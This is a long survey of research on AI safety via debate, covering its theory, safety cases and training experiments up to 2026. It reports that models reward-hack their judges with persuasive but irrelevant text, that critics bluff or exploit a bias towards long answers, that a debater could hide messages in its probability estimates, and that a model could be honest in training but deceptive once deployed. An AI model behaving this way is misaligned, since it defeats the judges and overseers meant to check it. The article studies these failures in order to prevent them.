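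Their first version had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and joined the paper as authors, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The main positive result on obfuscated arguments is therefore newer than its publication date suggests.

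### How much a judge has to read

If human time is scarce, it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict.

Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an even number of ones. After each bit, Alice writes down whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Bob points to a place where her tally goes wrong, which takes 20 bits because there are a million places to choose from. The judge reads those 20 bits, the tally before and after that place, and the bit in between, for a total of 23 bits instead of a million.

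The same trick works on the judge, because any judging procedure that runs in polynomial time is equivalent to a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice can write down the output of every gate, Bob can point to a wrong one, and a new judge only has to check that gate. If the circuit has s gates, the new judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. So for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The converse also holds, so the problems that a judge can settle by reading this few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information for each length of question.

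About 20 queries is the minimum for a million-bit question in which every bit matters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that 20 is enough however hard the question is to compute. If the original judge's circuit had a trillion gates, the formula would give 43 bits. The difference hardly matters for a human judge. Letting the judge choose at random which places to read would barely lower the minimum.

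A bigger problem is that the result measures how many bits the judge reads, but not how long each one takes to decide. One bit might record whether a crack looks new, which could take an engineer a day to decide. The theorem also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Alice's transcript can be as long as the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power and questions about human values among the open problems. They also ask whether debates between real language models would need as little reading.

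### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems allow human answers to vary but still treat those answers as the standard of truth. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) makes the weaker assumption that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

Even a tiny ε could be dangerous, because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. If people misjudge one soil question in a thousand, a dishonest debater that knows which one can steer every debate about a dam towards it. Irving's protocol lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, change some of the human answers. Alice then needs an argument that still holds when a certain number of answers are wrong. The case built on 12 tests could withstand one wrong answer, unlike the 100-step chain.

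Wei Dai objected that nobody could measure ε by experiment, because many of the questions people would have to judge have no known right answers. Researchers could estimate ε on questions with known answers, but they would then have to assume that people are equally reliable on the others.

Irving sees a limit to what any protocol can do. Debate is a shortcut to the conclusion people would reach if they worked through every branch of an argument. If a shared bias makes that conclusion wrong, debate may reach the wrong conclusion faster, though some protocols might tolerate some kinds of bias. He is particularly concerned about using these methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

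A low rate of wrong verdicts may not be enough for training. Most of the theory covers a single game before a known judge, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models how a system learns from a series of verdicts. It proves that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the system learns.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' errors follow a pattern that debaters could exploit. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. The researchers applied each style to the true side as often as to the false one. On average, using a manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage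 points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so unfiltered rhetoric would probably have a smaller average effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep the rhetoric that worked, and it could try far more than four styles. No single style had a significant effect.

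Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Juries would not correct an error like this. If three jurors each had those chances of being right and voted independently, their majority would be right 69% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second, raising the average only from 52% to 53%. A developer can cancel the effect by running each debate in both orders, but only because the researchers knew to look for it. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, still lists systematic human error as an open problem.

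### From theorems to a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe to use for a given purpose. In a 2025 sketch of one, Buhl and colleagues show where the theory of debate would fit. They first argue that debate could achieve outer alignment, meaning that training rewards the behaviour the developer wants. This requires good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Inner alignment means that the system has adopted the behaviour that training rewards. They argue that outer alignment, combined with continued training during use, gives enough inner alignment for low-stakes work.

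The links in this argument need different kinds of support.

| What has to be true | Kind of claim | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| The best play in a debate is honest | Theorem | Proofs for idealised debaters and judges |
| Obfuscated arguments do not pay | Theorem | Prover-estimator debate, which also rejects some sound arguments |
| Training comes close to the best play | Empirical | Open, since a model might avoid trying some strategies |
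| People usually judge correctly | Empirical | Experiments on questions with known answers |
| Continued training keeps the system honest in use | Empirical | Open |
| No single mistake does serious harm | Restriction on use | The developer's choice of tasks |

One objection is that a model could debate honestly during training because honesty wins, then behave differently once people rely on it. Its debate record would look the same as an honest model's. Better debate rules would not help, because the model would follow them during training too.

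Buhl and colleagues answer with the last two rows of the table. If training never stops, a model that begins to deceive its users starts losing debates, and further training pushes it back towards honesty. Suppose the developer holds a debate on one in every 100 reports, chosen so that the model cannot tell which. A model that began to write dishonest reports would produce about 100, on average, before one was debated. That may be tolerable if the reports are routine and someone can correct them later, but not if the first dishonest report persuades the councillor to fill the reservoir.

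So the reply leaves the objection unrefuted and limits the claim to work in which developers can tolerate discovering dishonesty after it has happened. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it.

Holland and colleagues describe a further gap, which remains even if every verdict is correct. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's probabilities only have to be roughly right, so she can shift each one slightly without losing and use the pattern of shifts to convey something unrelated to the question. Each shift carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to have the opponent look for persistent deviations across many rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

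*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including the one for debate, for departing from practice in industries where a safety case accompanies a system throughout its life and tracks the specific ways it could cause harm. A dam's safety case, for example, would cover what happens as the concrete ages and the river silts up. An equivalent safety case for an AI system would need much more than a proof that honesty wins a debate.

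## Training models by debate, 2023 to 2026

The experiments so far had not trained models to debate. Researchers used models as released, or picked the most persuasive of several arguments. But the 2018 proposal was a training method. In the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI compared it to the self-play that produced AlphaGo Zero, and its hopes for debate depended on the debaters being "properly trained".

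A judge who is usually right before training may become less accurate during it, because the model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge keeps making. In debate, an opponent is learning at the same time and can win by pointing out what the judge has missed. Only a training experiment can show whether the opponent learns to do this quickly enough and whether the judge accepts the corrections.

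In the 2018 proposal, the model chooses its own answer, so an experimenter can check whether training improves its answers. The earliest training experiments used a simpler design that assigned each debater an answer to defend. Training cannot improve assigned answers, so these experiments could only show whether the judge picked the right one more often.

### Debaters with assigned sides

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the first of these experiments in a progress update (Anthropic, 2023). Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, which fits the explanation that models were still too weak. Radhakrishnan therefore reduced the debate to one argument from each side, each written without seeing the other.

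The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. A model based on Claude 2 argued for both answers. Training rewarded the argument the judge preferred and penalised the other, by an amount that depended on the strength of that preference. The judge, also based on Claude 2, was learning too, from the correct answers to the training questions.

On 500 questions held back for testing, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions. The increase probably came mainly from training the judge, not the debaters, because each figure averages over debaters of different strengths. Radhakrishnan also found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. When one debater was much more skilled than the other, accuracy depended heavily on whether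 the stronger one was arguing for the correct answer.

A developer can train a judge this way only on questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan wanted to train the judge on several such tasks, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task. That would be much closer to the councillor's situation, since nobody could correct her verdicts on the dam. The experiment needed several suitable tasks, and he had only one. The update also didn't compare debate with consultancy.

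In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters' arguments. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without this step, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Michael says the judge in the study by Khan and colleagues had sided with the strongest consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy too easy to beat.

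The debater was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model by 2024 standards. It first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, the debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence showed which version had worked better.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their models with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Ordinary DPO doesn't account for how much better one output is. The variant converts the difference into a target probability, σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where r₀ and r₁ are the judge's expected confidence after each output, γ is 7 for debate, and σ converts any number into a probability. If one output leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target is σ(1.4), or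 about 80%. With 61% and 60%, the target is 52%, so the difference has almost no effect on training.

During training, the debater's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues then used two new forms of consultancy to test which part of a debate helped the judge. The figures below are averages over all stages of training.

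| Method | What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with each debater able to reply to the other | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy came from letting the judge compare two cases. The replies seem to have added little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies. Khan and colleagues had found much the same without training, and here too the benefit came mostly from evidence. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start, while the consultant seemed to quote less.

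The consultant may also have learned to exploit the particular judge it trained against. Debaters that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they learned would not have convinced other judges.

This was the first sign that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. The test was still favourable, because the judge was a more capable model than the debaters and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The debaters were also assigned sides, so they spent half of their training defending wrong answers, although the 2018 proposal was designed to avoid forcing any debater to lie.

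### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported a training experiment at Google DeepMind in which the model chose its own answer. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison, which found little benefit from debate when the judge could see everything. In the new experiment, the judge could again see all the text. The experiment used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students.

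One model played two roles, the solver Alice and the critic Bob, and learned from both:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. In some runs, Alice writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
5. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

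If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, with Alice and the judge but no Bob. Another run rewarded Alice according to the answer key to estimate how well she could do with a judge that never made mistakes. The other runs used the key only to measure results.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new generation of models might overtake the previous one that supervises it.

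| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique from Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Using the answer key produced a score 4.7 points higher than using the judge alone, and debate closed 2.1 points of that gap, or about 45%.

The results after the peak matter more than those two points. In the baseline, the judge's approval of Alice kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task better. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer.

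Kenton and colleagues could see the baseline decline because they had an answer key. A developer training a model to write dam reports would see only rising approval and have no reason to stop at the peak. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about zero for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and five of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.73. Alice then learns to be more convincing without getting better at solving problems, and the judge approves 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones. Her average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94, but the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.34. In the baseline, reward likewise rose while MCC fell.

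The transcripts show the same decline. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline solutions contained text meant to sway the judge and unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits in debate, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

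The evidence that debate had the higher peak is limited to four debate runs and three baseline runs, with a single run for the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was higher at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The debate runs also learned more slowly. They used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking, and a baseline trained equally slowly would show how much.

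Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might cycle, learning honesty and then forgetting how to expose lies. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, with no clear cycling afterwards. This method could miss a slow cycle, but the result is still encouraging, since nobody could check for cycles until models were trained to debate.

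### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob became the one hacking the judge. His critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised those that went over. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated.

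Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate results in judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. The 150-word limit restricts them, but some errors take longer to explain. An engineer showing the councillor why a soil calculation was wrong, for example, would first need to explain the calculation. A longer critique could help the councillor or mislead her, and the limit prevents both.

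The rules did not make Bob honest either. The usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. But he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution, so by late training he rarely conceded. He behaved the same way under a prompt that just told him to argue against her. Some of his objections identified real gaps in her reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

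The same pressure could also help the developer. In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, but wrong answers earned less reward, and after training she was about as accurate as she would have been without the instruction. The researchers call this a fairly mild test. A model that had learned to deceive its supervisors, and knew when it was in training, might be harder to correct.

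Bob struggled partly because he could not convince the judge. When the researchers rewarded him for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for him to learn from, or changed its verdict too rarely. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had found models that could detect flaws they could not state, but even a critic that can state a flaw may fail if the judge does not follow the explanation.

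The judge's instructions may have made this harder, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, whatever it thought of her reasoning. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so finding a wrong step was not enough, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In the 2018 theory, the judge avoids this work because the outcome of the whole debate depends on one small claim.

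### Rebuttals and weaker judges

Earlier experiments had found that extra rounds of debate helped little. Kenton and colleagues expected rebuttals to matter more for a judge that could not solve the problems alone, so they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

This judge was most reliable when it read a solution, critique and rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with only the solution. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, she was almost as accurate as she had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal had not helped with the ordinary judge in early tests.

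The players, however, did not behave as Kenton and colleagues had hoped. Bob often bluffed about what Alice had written, and Alice responded with accusations and emphatic formatting. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both, which Kenton and colleagues treat as tentative evidence that extra rounds help.

Mathematics was a convenient test because every problem had a checkable answer, but a developer with an answer key would not need debate. Google DeepMind's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, gives programming as an example of where a judge would be useful. Code should pass its tests and be easy to maintain, but maintainability is much harder to score automatically. Persuasive but unsound arguments may also be harder to expose in programming than in mathematics.

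### Better answers with a hacked judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with preliminary results from Wells and colleagues, who also used a weaker judge to train a solver and a critic on mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are now nearly useless, but it still accepts right solutions four times as often as wrong ones, so training still favours right solutions. Something similar happened at Google DeepMind when the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. The judge did worse, but Alice improved about as much as before.

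A developer who wants only the solutions might accept this, since users of a debate-trained model need not read any debates. But relying on it is risky, because the critic may find an objection that works equally well against every solution. Right and wrong solutions would then earn the same reward, and Alice would have nothing to learn from. The critic would also be no help to a person checking the answers.

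Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues because Wells's team used easier problems. The starting model could already solve and criticise most of them, and Kenton's team believes this led Wells's team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. That may be part of the explanation, but in Google DeepMind's experiments Bob also exploited the judge until the researchers limited Bob's critiques. The debate rules may therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the problems. Carro and colleagues, who reviewed both projects in October 2026, say that preventing judge exploitation "remains an open challenge".

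One possible remedy is to have another model check the critique, which could expose baseless objections. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Shao and colleagues used a similar method in large-scale training for mathematics in 2025, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

### Selection in place of training

Training runs are expensive, and when one fails, the cause may be the debate rules or the training settings. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried a substitute for training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, where N is the number of attempts to choose from. They simulated a better-trained critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score, and a better-trained solver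 by favouring the solutions that scored well despite those critiques. They applied the selection to each role separately, so they could see which role mattered.

One study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker open model as the judge, on 28 questions about programming, formal mathematical proofs and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy without a critic but raised it with one. Adding a rebuttal after the critique improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. Letting the solver reason for longer did not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, though it worked better than debate on formal proofs.

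Selecting better critiques brought no clear further gain. A critic that simply followed its prompt seemed to be enough, which is surprising for a method built on competition. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a fixed critic had done no better than the baseline, and they consider it essential to train Bob along with Alice.

The two results may be compatible. Selection treats each question separately, so it cannot find a trick that works on every question, but training can. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, what Alice learned about convincing the judge carried over better than the mathematics learned from the answer key. A fixed critic might therefore cope with 28 separate questions and still fail against a solver trained for thousands of steps to exploit what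 the critic misses.

Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic might help only once the solver has begun to exploit the fixed critic. Its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The debaters had no private reasoning, and critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by then.

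### An attempt to train provers and estimators

None of these experiments used the rules theorists had designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The claims were answers to QuALITY questions, and a stronger model checked the last subclaim in place of a person.

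The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The estimator trained after every round to reduce its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability it assigns to a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always assigns 50% scores 0.25. The prover trained every fifth round, with rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

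Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it barely changed from its starting model. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did little better. In one transcript, the subclaims were almost unrelated to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put each of them near 50% even though it could read the story.

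Guan and Hou diagnose a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps. A theorem can show that honest play is the best strategy, but training finds that strategy only if small steps towards it earn more reward. Here the rewards were noisy, partly because the prover's subclaims were too incoherent to check reliably. The prover had little to learn from, and its poor subclaims also made the estimator's task harder.

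The gap Guan and Hou describe is real, and Buhl and colleagues had already listed it as an open assumption in their safety case. But this experiment cannot establish that the gap caused the failure, because models that cannot split a claim sensibly would fail under any incentives. Guan and Hou say the problem is not only scale, yet they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. Training the largest version for 120 rounds took four days.

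The experiment also departed from the theory. The estimator gave a separate probability for each subclaim, but the protocol requires one for every combination of true and false subclaims. The estimator also trained on the stronger model's verdicts instead of playing a zero-sum game against the prover. Guan and Hou recommend starting with subclaims that a program can check, training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training it together with the prover. They left obfuscated arguments for later because their models had not yet learned to handle ordinary ones.

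## Staff, priorities, test questions and available models, 2018 to 2026

To explain why nobody ran an experiment, we have to look at what the people who could have run it were doing instead, and whether they had suitable models and test questions.

### Who worked on debate and amplification

Judging by the names on OpenAI's papers and posts, only about half a dozen people worked on debate there between 2018 and 2020, not counting contractors. In March 2019, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that nobody on the project had experience running experiments on people, although the plan depended on such experiments. The team's work with language models was still at what he called "zero step debate", in which a model answered a question and a person rated the answer. This is ordinary human feedback, without an opponent.

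Within a few years, the authors had moved to other projects or other organizations. Barnes was still at OpenAI when Filan interviewed her in April 2021, but she no longer worked on debate. Christiano left OpenAI that year and turned to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Amodei co-founded Anthropic the same year. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he led the scalable alignment team.

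Irving and Amodei may also have disagreed about how much the work mattered. In an August 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled an argument they had in 2018 or 2019. He said Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, while he himself distrusted that kind of generalisation. Someone with Amodei's view would have less reason to hurry with debate. We have only Irving's account, though, and Anthropic later ran debate experiments.

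In episode 16 of his podcast, Filan (2022) asked Irving what had happened to debate. Irving said he was still working towards it but had not built the full system, which would have long answers and many rounds. At DeepMind he had helped with three projects that he saw as parts of it. One used a language model to write huge numbers of questions meant to provoke another model into giving bad answers. Another estimated how uncertain a reward model should be. The third, GopherCite, trained a model to support its answers with quotations from sources.

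GopherCite had the closest connection to debate. A debate has to end at something the judge can check, and few interesting disputes end at a fact that everyone knows. Debaters can settle many more disputes if they can quote sources. Irving had earlier worked on summaries, partly because he thought a judge could check a summary using only the article, but he found that the best summaries also use outside knowledge, for example to explain jargon or convert a price into another currency.

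Ought also changed direction, finishing its experiments on judging arguments in parts at the end of 2019 and then building Elicit. Elicit first helped forecasters work out probabilities and later helped people review research. Ought presented it as a continuation of the same work, because Elicit supervises the steps of reasoning instead of only the result. Elicit's users also supplied questions they wanted answered. In the earlier experiments, choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing how to split it up.

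Ought had only ten people by the time Elicit was reviewing research. When a reader asked whether anyone apart from Elicit was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, answered, "Outside of Elicit, not sure." Ought had not given up on splitting questions into parts, but it had stopped testing whether groups of people could do it, and no other organisation had clearly taken over that testing.

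Debate fared better. Bowman's group at New York University took it up with collaborators at Anthropic, as he described in a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). The student debates took months, with participants coming in for several hours a week. Bowman's slides thank 51 people for contributions or advice, including Irving, Christiano, Barnes and Askell. That is a much larger group than OpenAI's in 2019, but it includes advisers and people who built datasets, so it is weak evidence of how many worked on debate full-time. Funders of the university's work included Schmidt Futures, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, Apple and Samsung.

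Fewer psychologists joined the work than Irving and Askell had hoped. Bowman still lacked good evidence on whether judges have blind spots that training cannot remove. He said the question seemed to "slip between the gaps" of established scientific fields.

OpenAI returned to the subject in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That December it offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. It disbanded the team in May 2024, a month before McAleese and colleagues published their work on models that criticise code.

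Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which published much of the recent theory of debate. He described its grant programme, the Alignment Project, as an attempt to build up the field. By August 2026 he had left and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to work on scalable oversight and complexity theory, among other subjects. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory, and said of alignment in general that "not much has been tried". He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise how much was left to do, but the small number of authors on the theory papers supports his view.

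### When models could argue well enough

GPT-3, released in 2020, could write a fluent paragraph for either side of a question, but it could not read a long story to find the decisive passage. By 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models that wrote useful critiques of summaries. Bowman said in December 2023 that models had become able to attempt debates about QuALITY stories only nine months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Reasoning models followed in late 2024. Irving thinks they became possible only once models could correct their own errors well enough to reason for a long time without going wrong, which he had expected to happen sooner.

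The table compares the date of each main test with the earliest year someone could reasonably have run it. The earliest years are judgments made with hindsight, and another person might put several of them a year earlier or later.

| Test | What it needed | Earliest year (judgment) | Reason for that year | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts debate before a lay judge | Two experts, a judge and problems with known answers | 2018 | No model needed | 2020, Barnes and colleagues |
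| People debate a hidden story | Readers, a judge and questions with agreed answers | 2018 | No model needed, and researchers could write the questions | 2023, Michael and colleagues |
| People answer a question in separate parts | Volunteers and a web app | 2018 | No model needed | 2020, Ought's film reviews, after a relay in 2018 |
| Theorem for debaters with limited computing power | Theorists | 2018 | No model or participants needed | 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
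| A model summarises books in parts | A model that can summarise a passage | 2020 | GPT-3 appeared | 2021, Wu and colleagues |
| Full amplification loop with a person choosing subquestions and no answer key | A model that can answer subquestions, and trained people | 2021 | The book project had most of the parts | None found |
| Models criticise summaries | A model that can name a flaw | 2021 | Models could already summarise and learn from human examples | 2022, Saunders and colleagues |
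| Models debate a hidden story | A model that can read the story and choose quotations | 2023 | GPT-4 could just about do it | 2023, Michael and colleagues, with a clear benefit in 2024 from Khan and colleagues |
| Models debate with nothing hidden | A critic better than the judge at finding errors, and a judge that checks | 2023 for an attempt, perhaps 2025 for a fair one | Reasoning models were more likely to meet both conditions | 2024, Kenton and colleagues, with a clearer benefit in 2026 from Elasky and colleagues |
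| Training debaters with assigned sides | Coherent debaters and a usable judge | 2023 | Earlier models lost the thread | 2023, Anthropic |
| Training a model that chooses its own answer | A model that can solve and criticise hard problems, and a weaker judge | 2025 | The models used for the test appeared that year | 2026, Kenton and colleagues |

Most tests that used models happened within about a year of becoming possible, but some that needed no model took five years. The delay in testing hidden stories looks longer than it was, because OpenAI's team had tried hidden texts in 2019 before choosing physics questions. OpenAI ran debates between people during those years but published no accuracy figures. Between the end of that project and the 2022 New York experiments, hardly anyone seems to have studied human debates.

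The dates for debates with nothing hidden are the least reliable, because nobody has checked whether pairs of models from 2024 or 2025 would have met the conditions that Elasky and colleagues proposed. The missing amplification experiment is also hard to date, because GPT-3 could answer simple subquestions but perhaps not reliably enough for a person to build on its answers over many rounds.

### Questions for the judge

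A test of debate needs a question that the judge cannot answer but the experimenter can score. The debaters also have to know more than the judge, or they will only be guessing. In 2019, Irving suggested finding two experts who agree on the answer and tossing a coin to decide which of them must lie. This works for a few debates, but a study with hundreds of debates needs many questions that experts have already checked.

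With QuALITY, researchers supplied one by hiding a story from the judge, but Bowman pointed out that this limits how long a debate can usefully run. The debaters quote from the story every turn, so in a long enough debate the judge will have read all of it and can ignore their arguments. Researchers also have to keep judges off the internet, where the stories are freely available, whereas a real supervisor would still need help even with internet access.

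To get around this, David Rein and others at New York University built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering) and released it in November 2023. People with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote its multiple-choice questions. The team checked that another expert in the same subfield could answer them, and that scientists from other fields did badly even after searching online for half an hour or more. In one question, a chemist has to follow a series of reactions and say how many distinct forms the final product can take. One clue is that an intermediate product is bright yellow, which a working chemist might know but many papers on the compound would not mention.

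GPQA resembles the councillor's problem with her dam much more than a hidden story does. Even with full internet access, she might not know enough soil mechanics to use what she found.

But the new questions were too hard for the debaters. GPT-4 with a search engine got 39% of them right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Bowman said debates between models on GPQA would have to wait for better models. Google DeepMind included the set in its 2024 comparison anyway, with a model as judge. Michael reported that debate had not shown a benefit on such tasks.

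Writing GPQA didn't require a language model, so a university could have paid scientists to write similar questions in 2018 and had other scientists debate them. The shortage of questions was therefore partly due to a lack of money and attention. But there was less reason to pay for a large set while models were far from being able to use it. Michael said in October 2024 that it was still difficult to design test settings that researchers could use repeatedly.

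Elasky and colleagues found that questions for model judges also go out of date as models improve. Questions like those in GPQA last much longer with human judges, because a physicist's knowledge of chemistry doesn't depend on which models are available. But human judges are slow and expensive, so most recent studies have used models instead.

### Whether ordinary feedback was good enough

Another possible reason for the delay is that RLHF worked well enough for developers to feel little need for a replacement.

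When Irving joined OpenAI in the summer of 2017, Christiano and Alec Radford had tried RLHF on language without success. It worked a few years later, and companies built large operations around it. People could still judge much of what the models produced, and more ratings and better data brought visible improvements. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the evidence of fairly good behaviour in current models comes from training systems that are below human level in many ways. A method designed for work beyond human judgment would have cost more, and its benefits might have appeared only later.

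Some of the most valuable tasks did not need a human judge either, because a program can often check a mathematical answer or run tests on code.

The case against this explanation is that ordinary feedback had known faults. Wen and colleagues found that it could raise human approval while correctness barely changed. Michael cited evidence that RLHF encourages models to mislead their raters as a clear sign that debate had a problem to solve. Bowman hoped debate could help with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Irving said that developers had tried very hard to stop reward hacking, but their released models still did it.

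These faults may not have made the alternatives seem urgent, though, because someone who accepts a convincing wrong answer doesn't complain about it. A company can therefore have a serious problem with its ratings even when very few of its customers are unhappy.

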